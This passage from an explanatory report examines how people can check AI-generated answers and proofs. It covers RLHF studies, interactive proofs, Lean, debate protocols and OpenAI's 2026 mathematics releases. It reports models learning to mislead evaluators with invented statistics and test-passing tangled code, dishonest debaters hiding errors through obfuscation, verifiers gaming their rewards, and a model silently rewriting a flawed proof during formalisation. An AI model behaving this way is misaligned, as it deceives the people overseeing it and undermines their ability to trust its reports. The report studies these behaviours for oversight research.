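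That comparison leaves out people who said they relied on what they already knew, who were much better at telling the answers apart (4.47 against 5.76). Across all the ratings, right answers scored about 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. Because every answer came with an explanation, it isn't clear how much people would have trusted the answers alone. Still, the result fits that of Palta and colleagues. People who go by how convincing an explanation sounds have very little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

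### Training on human approval

In these experiments, someone had to ask for the misleading arguments. A model might also learn to write them without being asked if its training rewards whatever people approve of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models this way, using a reward model in place of the people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this question using two tasks. In one, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

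Training raised people's approval rate for the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more accurate. On the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% when the reward model was specific to the task, and from 47% to 70% when it reflected general preferences. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators told the researchers why they had been convinced. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tend to write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

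Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. The program cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the policy couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. The trained policies ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

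Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose.

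Evaluators in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers after training, but the re-examination undermines the claim that ordinary training has this effect. A policy that can't find out the right answer can raise its score only by sounding better, much like the small policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on competition problems it couldn't solve. The programming result is less affected because the code cut off only about a third of the problems, but in that experiment the policy was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests.

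Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after approval training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. This result doesn't show whether people would have noticed the misleading language.

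### When explanations do help

Readers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they can check what an explanation claims. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones on easy questions (4.98 against 3.69) and in mathematics (4.98 against 3.95), where a reader can follow the steps. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. Wrong answers also scored higher in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), where a layperson can't check a medical fact just by thinking about it. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly note that an explanation's rating can depend on who rates it, since technical terms may convince a patient while a doctor may notice that the reasoning behind them is flawed.

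Readers can also check an answer by opening its sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Visible inconsistencies within an answer also made people more cautious. The benefit of warnings is less certain. According to the same paper, Bo and colleagues found that marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often slowed them down and didn't reliably help them judge when to rely on an answer. Presumably they also rejected more right answers.

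Arguments for and against an answer seemed to help participants in Palod and colleagues' study, but in Palta and colleagues' study they narrowed the gap between how people judged right and wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that participants differed in what they already knew. The exam problems in the first study were too hard for most participants, who could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones unaided, so almost any relevant information could help. The common-sense questions in the second study were easy, so the arguments mostly gave people reasons to doubt judgments that were already good.

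The exam study contains some support for this. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 56.7% when they also saw arguments for both sides. Those who said they knew the solution judged 80% correctly with the answer alone and 61.5% with both sides. There were few such cases, and different people saw the different formats, so this is suggestive at best. If it holds up, two-sided arguments are worth showing to people who would otherwise be guessing, and experts should perhaps form their own view before reading them.

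### Fluent writing as a lost signal

Readers have always used the quality of the writing as a shortcut for judging whether an argument is right. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, for its article *'Proof by intimidation'*, that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and stress the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

Good writing used to be evidence that a proof was sound because writing a good proof and finding one depend on much of the same understanding. Someone who doesn't know which step is difficult will spend a page on a trivial step and skip the difficult one. Suppose half of the proofs a journal receives are sound, and 80% of the sound ones but only 10% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written proof then has an 89% chance of being sound. But a language model can learn the style from many good proofs without being able to find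 a new one. If AI now polishes every submission, so that 95% of both kinds are well written, a well-written proof has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as any submission.

In Ajwani and colleagues' study, raters gave GPT-4's arguments for second-best answers 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness. The correctness score may be fair, because an argument can support a wrong answer by citing only the true statements that favor it, and the researchers found selective evidence in about four-fifths of these arguments.

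## Can a long argument be checked without reading every step?

Someone who can no longer go by the quality of the writing has to look at the steps. The obvious way to save effort is to check a random sample, but a single bad step can ruin an argument, and a sample will probably miss it. If a 50-step proof has one fatal error, a reader who checks 10 random steps misses it 80% of the time. Getting that risk down to 5% or less takes 48 checks. Sampling works much better when there are more errors to find:

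| Wrong steps out of 50 | Chance that 10 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a risk of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48 |
| 2 | 64% | 39 |
| 5 | 31% | 22 |
| 10 | 8% | 12 |
| 25 | 0.03% | 5 |

Anyone who wants to deceive a reader will try to produce the case in the first row. The survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* points out that one can write a "proof" of any false statement with a single, well-hidden error, as in the familiar proofs that 1 = 2.

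### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

In 1992, computer scientists showed how to rewrite any formal proof so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few random symbols. The verifier always accepts a valid proof that has been rewritten correctly. If the statement is false, the verifier rejects with at least some fixed probability, whatever the supposed proof contains and however long it is. If that probability is one half, repeating the check ten times leaves about a one in a thousand chance of accepting a false statement.

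The format encodes the proof so that a small change anywhere alters nearly all of the encoding. For example, 50 numbers can be encoded using arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009. Exactly one polynomial of degree 49 or less takes these values at the points 1 to 50, and the encoding lists its values at all 1,009 points. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 49 points, so changing one of the original 50 numbers changes at least 960 of the 1,009 entries, or 95%.

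The verifier also has to confirm, from a few entries, that the table comes from a polynomial and that the encoded steps obey the rules of logic, since an invalid proof can be encoded too. One way to check the steps is to turn the rules into equations between polynomials. If a step breaks a rule, its equation fails at most points, so a random point will probably reveal the error.

All this requires a proof in a formal language, because "the remaining cases are similar" can't be turned into an equation. The author also needs the complete proof before rewriting it, and the rewriting can take enormous amounts of time and storage. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022), the first such proofs would have taken thousands of years to produce for any practical computation, and each would have needed a hard drive the size of a planet. Later versions,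 in which the verifier sends several rounds of queries, are practical enough for cryptocurrency systems to use on large batches of transactions.

### Answers that come with a proof

The rounds of questions come from an older idea, the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a weaker verifier. The survey gives the example of someone who claims that an expensive wine tastes different from a cheap one. A sceptical friend pours a glass of one or the other at random and asks which it is. Someone who can't taste the difference has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so ten correct answers can convince the friend, even if the friend can't taste the difference.

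An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability, called the soundness error.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small language model to act as the prover. Its task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove the answer. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof is the pair 4 and −5, because

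$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18.$$

A verifier only has to check that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger. A wrong answer would fail at least one of these checks, whatever pair of numbers was supplied with it.

Amit and colleagues trained one model only to give answers, and it got 99.8% of them right. Their best self-proving model got 98.6% right and proved 96.0% of its answers. On 1,000 questions, the first model would get about two wrong, and the user wouldn't know which two. The self-proving model would get about 14 wrong, but all of them would be among the 40 answers it didn't prove, so the user can safely accept the other 960 without reading the proofs.

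The 99.8% is an average over questions like those in the test, so it guarantees nothing about any particular answer. Soundness holds for every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. Training and selection therefore can't defeat a sound verifier the way they defeat a reward model, provided that the soundness error is small enough (it is zero in the divisor task).

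Proofs can be hard for a model to learn to write even when the verifier is sound. When the team trained the model on finished proofs alone, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that reinforced accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. The 96.0% came from training on examples that also included intermediate steps of the calculation. A bigger limitation is that somebody has to write a verifier for each task and prove it sound, and these training methods produce a separate model for each task.

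### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is a general verifier for mathematics. The author writes a complete derivation in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step so that no person has to.

The user now has to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. The user also has to trust the definitions and any extra axioms, and to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim. At the end of the flamingo problem there are 30 pink birds and 6 white ones. Suppose someone claims that there are at least as many white birds as pink ones, and expresses this as "white minus pink is at least zero":

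```
example : (6 : Nat) - 30 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, so 6 − 30 is 0 in Lean. The proof is valid, but the author meant a different statement, which is false. If the author had written `Int`, for the integers, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem about natural numbers below zero can have any conclusion, since there are no such numbers.

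So people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Writing formal proofs has been the greater obstacle. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) recounts that AlphaProof, a system built to search for formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but needed intensive computation. At the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems with formal proofs.

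### Steps that rest on human judgment

Lean can't check a legal contract, because no program can decide whether each clause serves the client. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask how few human judgments a verifier needs to check an AI's conclusion on such a task. They treat human judgment as an oracle, which the verifier can consult without seeing how it reaches its answers.

There is no general way to check a long argument without reading every step. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation. Roughly, if the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the answers changed. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 judgments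 and would survive any 50 of them being wrong. To reach a false conclusion, a dishonest AI would have to misreport more than 50. Checking 59 judgments at random would miss all the misreported ones less than 5% of the time. The same number of checks would be enough for a million judgments if the conclusion could still survive 5% of them being wrong. If a single wrong judgment could change the conclusion, a 95% chance of catching it would take 950 checks out of 1,000.

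The AI might also report the answers truthfully but ask the oracle the wrong questions. The protocol therefore requires the AI to prove that each question follows from the task and the earlier answers. The AI must also send checksums (short summaries of its questions and answers) at the start, which keep it from changing them after it learns which ones the verifier will examine.

Robustness is a natural assumption when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence that point the same way. It doesn't fit the paper's own example, the claim that every passage in a contract is correct, because one bad passage makes that claim false. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make some tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority view. Doing this for each clause wouldn't be enough. With 100 clauses and nine opinions on each, altering five of the 900 opinions,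 all on the same clause, could hide an error in it. Finding at least one of those five with 95% probability would take about 400 random checks, while reading every clause once takes 100.

### Debate

A second AI could look for the bad clause instead. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which one model defends a claim and another attacks it. In the recursive version, the first model splits its claim into parts, the second picks a part to challenge, and they repeat this until one small question remains for a person to settle. An argument with a million steps takes about 20 rounds if each round halves the number of steps left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program that ends with the human judge checking which version of a library is in use, without needing to understand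 the rest of the code.

Debate replaces random sampling with an opponent who can point to the error. But a dishonest debater can construct an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can find. Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't give the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

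In prover–estimator debate, the second model doesn't have to find the error. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a human judgment settles the last one. Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover says that one of these probabilities is too low and the judge then settles that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average that comes to

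$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The obfuscated argument earns the prover nothing, although nobody has found the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win on average if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if a majority of studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. They also prove that some estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep that prover's average winnings low, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable.

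The guarantees are weak for an ordinary proof, in which every step matters. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the splitting, and the largest reward in any one round is 1. If every step matters, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims per split. Halving a 1,024-step proof ten times therefore guarantees an average reward of only $1/2^{11}$, or 1 in 2,048, so the training signal may be very faint. The estimator's costs also grow steeply with the number of subclaims per split, $q$, because one factor in them is $q\,2^{3q}$. That is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The paper claims a saving over writing out the whole argument only when a much more stable way of splitting it exists. (An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected by redefining stability.)

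Chen and colleagues object to debate more generally because it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. The experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, from 2023 and 2024, tested older forms of debate, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges. They showed some signs of more accurate judgments on standard datasets. It is not yet known whether real training would lead models to the honest strategies in the newer theorems.

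A human judge can also get the last question wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly. The paper instead treats the verifier as a person who may make mistakes, and sets one limit on how often that person accepts false claims and another on how often they fail to verify true ones.

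### Training the verifier as well

The verifier can also be a trained model, which saves people from writing one for every task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies these verifiers and contrasts them with the hand-written ones in self-proving models. In a prover–verifier game, developers train the prover and verifier together. Kirchner and colleagues used such a game in 2024 to make language models write solutions that people can follow more easily. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. One prover is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and another for wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier therefore gets practice only against the kinds of deception that the second prover discovers, and nothing comparable to a proof of soundness covers the other kinds.

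DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checks them itself. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is an expert's, so it could get full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while listing problems that didn't exist. To prevent this, the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgment. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores became no more accurate. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

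Before further training, the model that wrote the proofs tended to rate them as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team changed this by basing 76% of the model's reward on the proof's score and 24% on the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof rated as perfect gets 0, a worthless proof with an accurate description of its flaws gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

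For the hardest problems, the system writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It uses the criticisms to write improved versions, and stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the system had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of the 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It got 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

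All 20 of those solutions had passed all 64 checks. This is much better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring. But even if none of the 20 proofs was flawed, the error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Repeated checks help only with errors that the model sometimes detects. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. If the model never detects that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one. Some of the judges that Naik and colleagues tested filled in gaps in other models' proofs, and a model may be especially likely to do this when it checks its own.

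Like best-of-N selection, the search also makes it more likely that at least one flawed proof will pass the verifier. It can produce 512 new proofs per round, or more than 8,000 over 16 rounds. If all of them were flawed and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all 64 checks, the chance that at least one passed would be about 56%.

Meta-verification examines only the flaws that the verifier has reported, so it can remove false alarms but can't find what the verifier missed. In the last two rounds of training, the team replaced human labels with automatic ones, which counted a proof as correct if meta-verification confirmed none of the reported flaws. A flawed proof could therefore enter the training data labeled as correct and teach the verifier to accept more like it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.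 That is reassuring about typical proofs, but less so about errors subtle enough for experts to miss as well.

Yang and colleagues warn that models, training tasks and evaluators that develop together may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem because training a prover doesn't change it. Shao and colleagues hope to use informal reasoning to guide the search for proofs that a program like Lean can check.

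## What did the AI-written proofs released in 2026 show?

During 2026 OpenAI released AI-written proofs of research problems, at first a few at a time and by October in the hundreds. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model in February on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that specialists had set in their own fields. OpenAI published every attempt. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten were probably correct. One proof that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In May a model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked that proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

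By 1 August OpenAI had published solutions to ten more problems, along with proofs in Lean. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Lean couldn't have caught this, because a formal proof doesn't record whose ideas it uses.

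### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a breakdown can happen. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

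OpenAI released two proofs of the theorem, one in Lean and one in a paper for people to read. Few people could have read the paper by the time the news came out, so the first reports relied on Lean's check of the formal proof. Quanta Magazine wrote that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that it "all but guarantees its correctness". These statements are fair if they refer to the theorem, but Lean had not checked the proof in the paper.

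On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two don't match. One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which limits how rough the solution of an auxiliary equation can be. The paper and the Lean code give these bounds:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

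Here $F$ is a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero, $N$ takes its derivative in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ undoes that. The $C^m$ norm of a function is the largest absolute value reached by the function or any of its derivatives up to order $m$. The paper bounds $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$ using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that uses $m+5$.

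The paper's proof needs four extra derivatives of $F$ and the Lean proof needs five, because they bound a sum of waves differently. Write $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$. Taking a derivative multiplies a wave by at most about $|k|$, and undoing $N$ can do the same, so taking $m$ derivatives of the result multiplies each wave by at most about $|k|^{m+1}$. If $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about $n$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the total behaves like the sum of $1/n^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that leaves $|k|^{-4}$, which is faster decay than the sum needs and requires the fifth derivative. The paper's argument for four derivatives looks sound, but Lean never checked it.

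The other, more substantial mismatch is in how the paper and the Lean proof bound a certain integral to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound uses only a measure of how large the difference in velocity is, while the Lean bound also uses how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof also splits the integral differently and uses other inequalities. Neither bound follows readily from the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

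### What the mismatch undermines

Bastounis and colleagues explain how such differences arise. A model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. A revision can repair an error or replace the whole argument, and either counts as success. In one small example, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. The proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

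The mismatch therefore means that the Lean check is not a reason to believe the paper. It doesn't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about whether it is. It also doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That may well be true, but OpenAI would then be conceding the main point, because checking one proof in Lean doesn't show that a different one is correct.

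How much this matters depends on what a reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can take the five-derivative version from the code, but would have to check the four-derivative version themselves. Someone who wants to understand why the flow breaks down will read the paper, which needs to be checked as carefully as any other.

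Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their claim is about a single method that would work for every possible text, so a specialist can still compare a particular paper with its code lemma by lemma, though Bastounis and colleagues found even two such comparisons very time-consuming.

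### The 722 manuscripts

On the day that study appeared, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Infobae, citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gives the number as 300 in Information Age (2026), which is consistent with Infobae's figure if each manuscript has one main result, since 300 is about 42% of 722. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished articles and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

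OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, according to Mint, which cites Retraction Watch. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae, Mint and Information Age don't mention any later withdrawals or report how many manuscripts independent mathematicians have examined.

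Without that count, the known errors don't give an error rate. Dividing the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts by 722 gives 2.4%, but this treats every manuscript that nobody has read as correct. The table shows how the figure would change if all 17 problems had turned up among a smaller number of manuscripts that someone had read carefully:

| Manuscripts read carefully | Withdrawn (3) | Withdrawn or revised (17) |
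|---|---|---|
| 722 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 17% |
| 50 | 6% | 34% |

So the share needing correction is at least 2.4%. Even a rate based on the right number of readings could mislead, because experts probably start with famous problems or suspicious-looking papers, which may contain more or fewer errors than the rest. The 14 revisions also include both faulty proofs and faulty citations, and the three withdrawals stem from one mistake.

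A random sample would avoid most of this. Someone could draw 60 of the 372 groups by lot and have specialists check every manuscript in them, about 116 on average. Drawing groups instead of single manuscripts makes sense because related papers can share an error. If six of the 60 groups contained a serious error, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%. Sampling results with and without Lean proofs separately would be even better. When a result has a Lean proof, a specialist who cares only about the theorem needs to read just the formal statement, but when it doesn't, the specialist has to read the proof.

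The specialists would also have to report the manuscripts they couldn't follow. If they left these out, the estimate would probably be too low, since errors are more likely to remain in a text that nobody can follow.

### Failures that OpenAI hasn't published

Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says there are thousands. Publishing them would show how often the model succeeds and help readers judge how far to trust the results OpenAI released.

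Suppose that the model finished 4,000 proofs, of which 400 were right, and that OpenAI's checks before release passed 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then have released 360 right proofs and 36 wrong ones, so 9% of the released proofs would be wrong. If the model had finished only 500 proofs, again with 400 right, the same checks would have passed only one wrong proof, or 0.3% of those released. Attempts that the model gave up on wouldn't raise this percentage, because they produce no proof to release. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts failed and whether those attempts ended in a wrong proof or in no proof. First Proof was much smaller, but its readers at least knew that there had been ten attempts.

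### How mathematicians reacted

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half. Others were more enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release began a new era. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of one proof that a human author would have got "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. Roberts reports this remark in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, along with the alarm of colleagues who fear for peer review and graduate study.

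Much of the criticism was about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it out as a journal editor. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power, not of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

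These views conflict less than they seem to, because a result can be both true and badly explained. Someone still has to spend weeks checking whether it is true. OpenAI published first and left that work to people who hadn't asked for it, though it has announced funding for workshops and conferences on the results. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, made a related complaint at the Royal Society in late October that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

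Lee also asked a chatbot, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. She takes this as a sign of how hard the papers are to follow. The reply isn't evidence of an error, because as she quotes it, it doesn't identify a faulty step, and she doesn't report that anyone checked the verdict. AI judges also reject correct proofs, especially under strict instructions, and a rejection is weak evidence if the judge rejects correct and incorrect proofs almost equally often. The sign error is much better evidence, since anyone who knows the subject can see that the line is wrong.

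### Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced results on three more problems. It published the model's output for two and withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had shown that the full theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Proving that it does is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half, known as the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first half, but it also announced existence proofs for theories that include matter particles.

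According to the announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model had written its Yang–Mills proof by 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October. A committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross and including Douglas, then withheld the material until it could convince itself the proof was correct. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on such releases called for immediate publication.

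In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that the committee was checking whether the formal definitions and problem statements agreed with the standard ones, and whether the Lean proof matched the informal one. They didn't try to read the proof step by step. A week later they declared themselves satisfied. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that the Lean code appeared on GitHub on 10 November. The code runs to about a million lines. The written proof stayed secret, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

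In a fuller account on 25 November, the committee reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction rests on. They write that the hard part of a problem like this is making sure that the theorem proved is the one announced.

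Woit thinks that the result still falls short of the announcement. The day after the code appeared, he pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs by compactness alone. Such a proof takes a series of ever finer approximations and shows that some of them approach a limit, without necessarily establishing the limit's properties. The limit can lack a property that every approximation has, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive but approach 0, which isn't. Every approximation could therefore describe particles that interact while the limit describes particles that don't. To qualify, a compactness proof must also establish further properties of the limit, such as a mass gap, and Woit says that OpenAI hasn't established any comparable ones.

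The committee meant its stronger tests to show that the limit is the right theory, so the dispute is about whether those tests are sufficient. The committee's judgment carries some weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" and guessed that a proof of the mass gap is far off. But neither that remark nor the committee's November statements address Woit's point about the excluded kind of proof.

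The committee argues that its experience shows the value of checking before release, and it did find shortcomings. But Woit objected within a day of seeing the code, so publishing everything at once might have exposed the weak theorem just as quickly. The committee now accepts that a group like itself shouldn't set the rules for delaying a release. On 25 November it published all the remaining material, including the 1,147 pages, and marked it as unassessed.

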